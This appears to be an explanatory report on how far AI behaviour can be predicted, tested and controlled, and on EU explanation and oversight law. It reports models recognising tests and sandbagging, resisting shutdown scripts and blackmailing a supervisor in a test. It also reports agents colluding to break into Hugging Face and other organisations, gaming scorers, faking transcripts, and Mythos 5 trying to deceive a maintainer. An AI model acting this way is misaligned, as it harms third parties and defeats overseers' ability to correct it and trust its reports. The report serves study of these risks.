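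Experts have also underestimated how fast scores would rise. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the experts gave the eventual outcome about a 21% chance and the superforecasters about 9%. These forecasters also had to guess how much companies would spend and what methods they would invent, so their errors don't show that a particular model's scores are unpredictable. But a government that had put off preparing for an ability until experts expected it would probably have been too late.

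### How many clean tests are enough

Once a model exists, developers can test it directly. Suppose it fails with probability p each time anyone uses it, and each use is independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so statisticians set the limit where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 1,000 failures daily.

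Most tests are much smaller than this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use handle billions a day. A model that shows no failures on 1,000 prompts could still fail 0.3% of the time, which would mean three million failures in a billion uses.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. To learn more from a small test, Jones and colleagues measured each prompt's probability of producing the harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. They could often calculate this probability from the model's word probabilities. They then looked at how the highest probability rose as they sampled more prompts.

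The pattern is easiest to see in powers of ten. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10^(−6) chance of success and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^(−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 should succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Testers would have forecast a serious weakness before any of their prompts had worked.

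The researchers tried this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts can warn a developer of likely trouble in time to fix it before release, but an error of a factor of ten could mean 10,000 failures a day instead of 1,000. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, which is too little to extrapolate from a typical test to billions of uses. They also assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts, but real attackers change their methods when the old ones fail.

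### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness undermines both calculations, which are valid only if tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 30,000 of three million clean tests are then evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the developer learns nothing about real use. In practice, developers don't know which tests a model has recognised, so they can't correct for this exactly.

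In 2025 researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and from the MATS training programme measured how well models tell tests from real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers scored higher on the agent transcripts, at 0.996. The models also tended to mistake real use for tests, which suggests that a suspicious model may sometimes behave in real use as it does under test.

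Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo reported that training OpenAI's o3 model against covert misbehaviour had cut such behaviour from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. However, the model also wrote more often about being tested, and they found that this reasoning itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

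Tests of newer models in 2026 also found evaluation awareness, but the testers measured it in different ways, so their figures aren't comparable with one another:

- Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.
- OpenAI found more signs of it in the later GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.
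- Anthropic examined its Claude Mythos 5.2 model with interpretability tools during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, an AI judge scored the model at 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, meaning that awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post on the Mythos figures, argues that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That omission matters more than the exact percentage, because a developer can adjust a test result only if it knows the direction and size of the error. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says the models' suspicion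 makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models behaved worse in a test than in real use. People usually worry about the opposite. The study compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

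The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. In a further experiment, telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose improved their results and telling them a wrong one worsened them. The tests were matched to real cases only approximately, but this experiment is good evidence that what a model thinks a test is for affects its behaviour.

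A small outside test of Anthropic's models fits this explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that gave models a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same change to the prompt reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Still, if recognising a test makes one model look safer and another look more dangerous, evaluators can't predict behaviour in deployment by applying the same adjustment to every model's test scores.

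Models could also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model might hide a dangerous ability so that it is more likely to be released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. This means a low score can't establish that a model lacks an ability, although the finding doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted.

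### One model with three time horizons

A test result also depends on what the testers count as success. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

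METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
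| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That suits an employer who wants the job done as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solutions it never produced, though finding the loophole may take skill that a security officer should know about. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids both errors but leaves no data for several long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

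METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. A regulator who rewarded developers only for clean test results would make this problem worse.

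### What each kind of prediction can support

Developers can predict average loss well and average scores on familiar tasks fairly well. Tests can also rank models correctly even when their estimates of how often a behaviour occurs are wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on the company's test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use. A hospital could use such a ranking to choose between two models, but not to decide whether the better one is safe enough.

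Particular actions are harder to predict. Developers can run copies of a model to see how often it takes each action, which Yampolskiy's proof does not rule out, but small uncertainties add up over a long task. If a developer could predict each of an agent's steps with 99% accuracy, with independent errors, it would predict all 100 steps of a task correctly only 37% of the time (0.99^100).

A gradual release can provide enough uses to estimate the rate of rare failures, which testing can't. A company that expects a billion uses a day could start with 1% of them, or ten million. One day without a failure would put the rate below about three in ten million, and because the uses are real, the model would have no artificial test to recognise. The company must be able to notice every failure and tolerate the first one, so this method suits wrong answers about train times much better than attacks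 on power grids.

Tests cannot include situations that nobody has imagined. OpenAI accepts that it cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it tries to make its tests more like real work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Infobae notes that inconsistent answers from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation, even one built from real conversations. OpenAI has since added to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations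 had made the company less certain.

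## Can capable AI agents be corrected, contained and shut down?

Developers who can't predict everything an agent will do need a way to stop it when it goes wrong. To shut it down, someone has to notice the problem in time and find every running copy. The agent may also do better at its task by staying on, which would give it an incentive to avoid shutdown. Theorists have mostly studied this incentive, but the outcomes of the 2026 incidents depended mainly on how long people took to notice the problem.

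Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people alter it or turn it off. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015. They also wanted such an agent not to deceive its programmers, to repair safety measures that break, and to stay correctable as it develops. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the main arguments that agents that accept shutdown are hard to build, and concludes that each argument needs further assumptions or more evidence before it supports fears of a catastrophe.

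### The off-switch game

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear death, because being switched off would stop it from completing nearly any task. A robot that has to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would change if the robot wanted whatever was good for a person but was unsure what that was.

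In their game the robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the off switch. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Its three options have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
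- Waiting for a human who knows the action's value: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human presses the switch only when the action would do harm. A robot that disabled the switch would lose those 6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human, and that it does better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

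If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing from the off switch, because acting and waiting for the human both earn 10. If the human mistakenly stops even 5% of good actions, waiting earns only 9.5 on average, so the robot does better to act without asking.

Even a robot that is unsure whether an action is good may bypass its off switch if it expects the human to make enough mistakes. Suppose the robot gives the action a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 7 on average, and letting a human who never errs decide is worth 9. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, letting them decide is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e, which is less than 7 once e passes about 18%. A robot that expects a higher error rate would bypass the switch for the human's own good. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell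 and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They modelled human error with one formula, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes.

These conditions are harder to meet with advanced AI. An agent's doubt about what people want should shrink as it learns more about them, and people will look more error-prone to it as it becomes more capable than they are. It may also know things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an agent with such knowledge may avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. For example, an agent about to restart a hospital's computers might know that the backup has finished, while the manager on duty does not and would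 stop the restart. If the agent had no time to show the manager proof, it would serve the hospital better by restarting them without asking.

The game also assumes that the robot already cares about the human's interests. It explains why an agent that cares about those interests would accept correction, but not how to train an agent to care about them.

### Why an agent might interfere with the button

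In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published three theorems about agents, whatever their goals. He wanted an agent that would shut down when someone pressed a button, would not cause or prevent the button press, and would otherwise do its job competently.

Imagine an agent that packs crates in a warehouse. It expects to pack ten crates today if it keeps running and two if someone presses the button. There is a 10% chance of that if it leaves the button alone, 1% if it interferes to protect itself, and 90% if it tries to get the button pressed. On average it will pack:

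- 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 crates if it leaves the button alone
- 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92 crates if it protects itself
- 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 crates if it tries to get the button pressed

An agent that cares only about crates will try to stop the shutdown button from being pressed. If shutdown led to 12 crates, it would try to get the button pressed instead. Thornley's first theorem generalises this to any agent whose preferences meet six conditions. Most are standard in decision theory. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

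An agent would leave the button alone if it expected exactly ten crates whether or not the button was pressed, but one extra crate in either case would give it a reason to interfere. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent in this way if it can rank every pair of outcomes. His third suggests that the more an agent cares about the future, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button.

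Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so it should change what the agent expects to happen. An agent that respects people's wishes will also mind defying them, contrary to Thornley's sixth condition. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of a catastrophe only if agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. This criticism of the theorem is fair, but whether agents will be like that depends on what training produces, which no theorem about shutdown can settle.

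Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in the argument. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and showed that in some unfamiliar situations most of those goals favour staying on. As with Arvan's argument about testing, the weak point is giving every possible rule equal weight. A model that has learned not to delete one customer's files is unlikely to delete the next customer's, even though a rule protecting only the first customer's files would also fit its training.

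### Agents that do not mind how long they run

Thornley proposes an agent that doesn't rank every pair of outcomes and has preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, it would rather pack ten crates in a day than eight, but it would have no preference between packing ten crates in one day and twenty in two. Adding a crate to either option would not create a preference, as it would if the agent valued the two equally. Such an agent would have no reason to delay its shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences of this kind with the uncertainty that makes the robot defer in the off-switch game.

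Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 with small agents that collected coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game last longer. After training, the agents chose almost at random between short and long games. They collected nearly as many coins as the chosen length allowed.

Thorstad thinks an agent that chooses at random between short and long games loses too much. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten, an ordinary agent will play the long game and get ten, while one that chooses at random will average 5.5. The more coins the long game offers, the larger the loss. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because they compare each game only with the best possible game of the same length.

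How much this matters depends on the job. A company might accept a large loss from an agent that could do enormous damage, but not from one that answers customers' emails. The grid experiments also can't show whether the same training would work on a language model that plans for days and can avoid shutdown in ways its developers haven't thought of.

### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether existing models would let people turn them off. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, managed to keep answering in 88% to 95% of runs.

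One explanation is that the instructions conflicted. The researchers had told the models to solve the problems but had not said that shutting down mattered more. When they added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

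Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told three models that to comply, they should keep asking for the next problem. The models stopped resisting shutdown. They also didn't resist when told that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with something more capable. A model trying to survive should have resisted harder after that warning, so the models were more likely trying to finish the task than to protect themselves.

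This is only partly reassuring. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish some maths has still disabled it, and operators can't foresee every conflict between their instructions.

Conflicting instructions explain less of Claude 4's behaviour in a test that Anthropic reported the same year. The model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad replies that everyone involved accepts that tests of this kind are very limited, and that the Palisade experiments covered a single task with little potential for harm. The experiments show that some models will resist shutdown in some circumstances, but not how often they would in ordinary work or in an emergency.

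### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to finish a task. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be closed to the internet. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these were impossible. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat.

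METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, is the fullest outside account. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

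The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the others. METR's report describes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. The case shows that an agent can recognise a limit and still cross it, but it doesn't test Thorstad's claim about urgent requests, because nobody had asked the agents to stop.

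The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. The damage could have been much worse if anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets that Hugging Face's users download, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of this.

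Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and announced three days later that an autonomous AI system had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own network started an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

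OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Agents began misusing the same internal software service in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

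Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could stop the agents, but only in stages. It halted the tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since found. Stopping the original agents would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model had found material left behind by the attackers and used it to regain administrator access to the service.

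### Breaches that went unnoticed for months

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models had reached the internet during tests involving an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

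Two of the three organisations that Claude models breached during cybersecurity tests had not noticed the breaches, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Developers therefore can't rely on victims to raise the alarm the way Hugging Face did.

The models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. This made them more dangerous because they treated real companies as part of the test.

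Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this had happened, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a check of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of finding none. The true rate is probably higher, because Anthropic's search was incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts it had missed. The incident had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

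### Agents with permission to use the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident from 25 to 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge, and they did not break out of its test environment. AISI found that in ten of 122 runs, agents went beyond the challenge and targeted real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

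In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade a volunteer who maintains open-source software to accept harmful code. The volunteer refused. According to Scientific American, the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, says that the attempts failed, that no harm is known to have resulted, and that it is unclear how far the model understood that the people were real.

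AISI itself discovered the activity and contained it within about an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

The organisations running the tests took very different lengths of time to discover what their agents had done:

| Incident | Began in 2026 | Discovered | Delay |
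|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | By 24 July | About three months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About seven months |
| AISI's tests on the live internet | 25 July | Probably 28 July | About three days |

### What the incidents show about present safeguards

An off switch helps only if people learn they need it before the damage is done. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, while the agents took over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Making the agents more willing to accept shutdown would not have helped OpenAI make that connection sooner.

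Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. OpenAI unintentionally gave agents impossible tasks, let many of them share one set of credentials, and restarted testing before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood that agents were communicating with each other. Anthropic's models reached the internet from tests that they treated as simulations. Engineers know how to fix faults like these, and OpenAI has since restricted network access, added separate layers of isolation and centralised its incident response. Anthropic later decided to postpone training its next model while it improves security, which shows that a developer can slow down when it sees a reason to.

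Most of the agents also lacked the protections that customers' versions have. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its usual instructions and software for programming agents cut the tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. Outsiders have not confirmed these figures. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough at this scale. Applied equally to the roughly 700 attackers, it would have left about seven, and the agents in July shared whatever they discovered.

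Reviewing what agents do also depends on accurate records. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in faking some entries. The cases METR saw were small tests, meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better fakes.

METR's investigation had other limits. It covered only the dates OpenAI had set and seven questions the two organisations had agreed on, and OpenAI could remove confidential material. The three investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They couldn't run the main model, and how its behaviour arose in training was outside their remit. OpenAI's explanation, that training had rewarded similar cheating, is plausible, but it therefore rests largely on the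 company's own evidence.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The case for an industry-wide pattern is now stronger than in July, when Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish one. The count doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many incidents went undetected.

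### Why far more capable systems are a separate question

The incidents are poor evidence about an agent that is trying to avoid human control. The July agents were trying to get a better score on a test. They wrote openly about their plans in their chains of thought, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to obstruct human reviewers. Aguirre's argument concerns an opponent that anticipates its overseers' moves, and none of these agents is known to have done that.

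The agents also ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. If an agent copied its own weights to machines elsewhere, its developer could not shut down the copy, much as developers already cannot shut down open-weight models that other people run. Whether an agent could do this depends on its skill and on the developer's security, and both are changing.

OpenAI plans to rely on several independent barriers so that no single failure lets an agent escape. If two barriers each stop 99% of escape attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 will get through both, but agents that make tens of thousands of attempts will still probably succeed. Barriers also often share a weakness. In July, agents reached the internet through the service that was supposed to make internet access unnecessary.

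More capable agents would probably find such weaknesses faster, but developers can also use AI to look for them first, as OpenAI has begun to do. The 2026 incidents don't show which side will improve faster. Developers could learn more by running exercises on a sealed network. One team would instruct agents to escape or resist shutdown, and a second team, not knowing when the attempt would come, would try to catch them. The most informative result would be how long the second team took to stop the agents, compared with how long the agents needed to do serious damage.

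## What can regulation require when explanations are incomplete?

A regulator could require shutdown exercises, because nobody has to understand an agent to time how long a team takes to stop it. Many other legal duties require more knowledge, such as a bank's duty to explain why its software refused a loan, or an official's duty to judge whether an AI system's advice is sound. If nobody can do these things, the duties may produce only paperwork.

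### What a refused borrower can find out

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people some right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and Article 15 entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules just by having an employee sign off on decisions that simply follow the score.

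An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU ruled on the case in February 2025. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary, a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that customers can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It could do this by telling them how much the result would have changed with different data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

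The ruling therefore doesn't require the kind of complete explanation that is impossible for complex models according to information theory. A copy of a model's weights would be complete but would fail the court's test.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants out of 100 and the bank lends to anyone who reaches 60. It refuses an applicant who scores 57, then runs the model again with one fact changed at a time:

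| Change to the application | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment last year | 63 | Approved |
| Income €3,000 higher | 59 | Refused |
| Address in the next district | 61 | Approved |

Each row is a faithful explanation because it reports what the model does. The bank can give this explanation without knowing why the model treats addresses that way, and it can also list the data it used. It probably can't state the general principle by which the model weighs a hundred facts together. If the bank asked a chatbot to write a reason for the refusal, the reason might sound convincing but not be the one "actually applied".

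The bank can also mislead the applicant with a true answer. If its letter mentions only the missed payment, the applicant will not learn that their address also mattered, and the address's influence could be a sign of ethnic discrimination. Applicants and regulators would be better protected if they could choose which facts to change. The ruling helps a little, because a company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

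Answers of this kind are harder to give if a language model reads two years of bank statements and writes an assessment. The bank can't alter a single entry for missed payments, and the model may reach a different verdict each time it runs, so the bank would have to repeat each test many times and report how often the result changed. Mondaq's *What constitutes meaningful information about automated decisionmaking* quotes European regulators' guidance that complexity is "no excuse" for failing to inform people. That is reasonable for loans, because a bank that can't explain its language model could use a readable model instead, as Rudin recommends.

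Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess credit. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A bank could explain the system's role by stating that nobody scoring under 60 gets a loan. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must also let people challenge the decision effectively. Telling applicants only the pass mark would not let them do that.

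Article 13 of the Act protects the bank rather than the borrower. It requires the supplier to give the bank enough information to interpret the system's output and use it properly. The supplier can get much of this information by measuring how the system performs. For example, a supplier that finds the system is wrong about 12% of applicants under 25 can warn the bank without knowing the cause.

These duties do not yet apply to lenders. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the start date for high-risk systems in fields such as credit, employment and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, people refused a loan will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

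### Supervisors who miss the machine's mistakes

Article 14 of the AI Act, which also does not apply until December 2027, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when something is wrong, reject its output and stop it. The article also covers the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

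After studying 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, Ben Green concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a poor algorithm and then blame front-line staff for its mistakes. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people who were given a risk score to help them predict defendants' behavior were less accurate than the score alone, and couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. These were paid participants recruited online, so judges might do better.

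Experts also make this mistake. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. This counts against the argument that people and machines should do better together because they make different mistakes. The combination did help on tasks where people alone had been better than the AI. If that pattern holds, human oversight will add less as models improve, unless the overseer has information the model lacks.

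An official hearing an appeal against a bank's automated refusal often has information that the system lacked. For example, the applicant can explain that a missed payment happened during a stay in hospital, which the bank's records don't show. Hearing appeals is a better use of human judgement than asking an employee to approve 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, which allows 72 seconds for each.

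Better designs can also reduce automation bias. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, such as having them make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, although participants liked the most effective ones least. Regulators could also copy a method from airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records how many the screener spots. A regulator could likewise plant faulty refusals among a bank's real ones. If the reviewers caught only 30% of them, the bank could not claim that its staff kept the model's errors under control.

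Green would require agencies to produce this kind of evidence and then submit their plan for public approval before they adopt an algorithm. His proposal makes sense because human oversight may or may not work as a safeguard. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, which is different from measuring whether they catch its errors.

### Reports of incidents that nobody has noticed

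A law can also require developers to test models and report failures, even when no one can explain how the models work. This makes the developer pay for the evidence. However, tests that find no failures still leave a lot of uncertainty about rare ones, especially if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. If the developer is allowed to release the model anyway, the public bears the risk of those failures.

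Incident reports add evidence from real use. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life. But developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to believe an incident has happened. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its earliest known breach, and would have complied with this rule by reporting the breach within three days of discovering it. Whistleblowers may help, because employees sometimes know of problems before managers admit them. The California governor's office (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the main features of the state's law.

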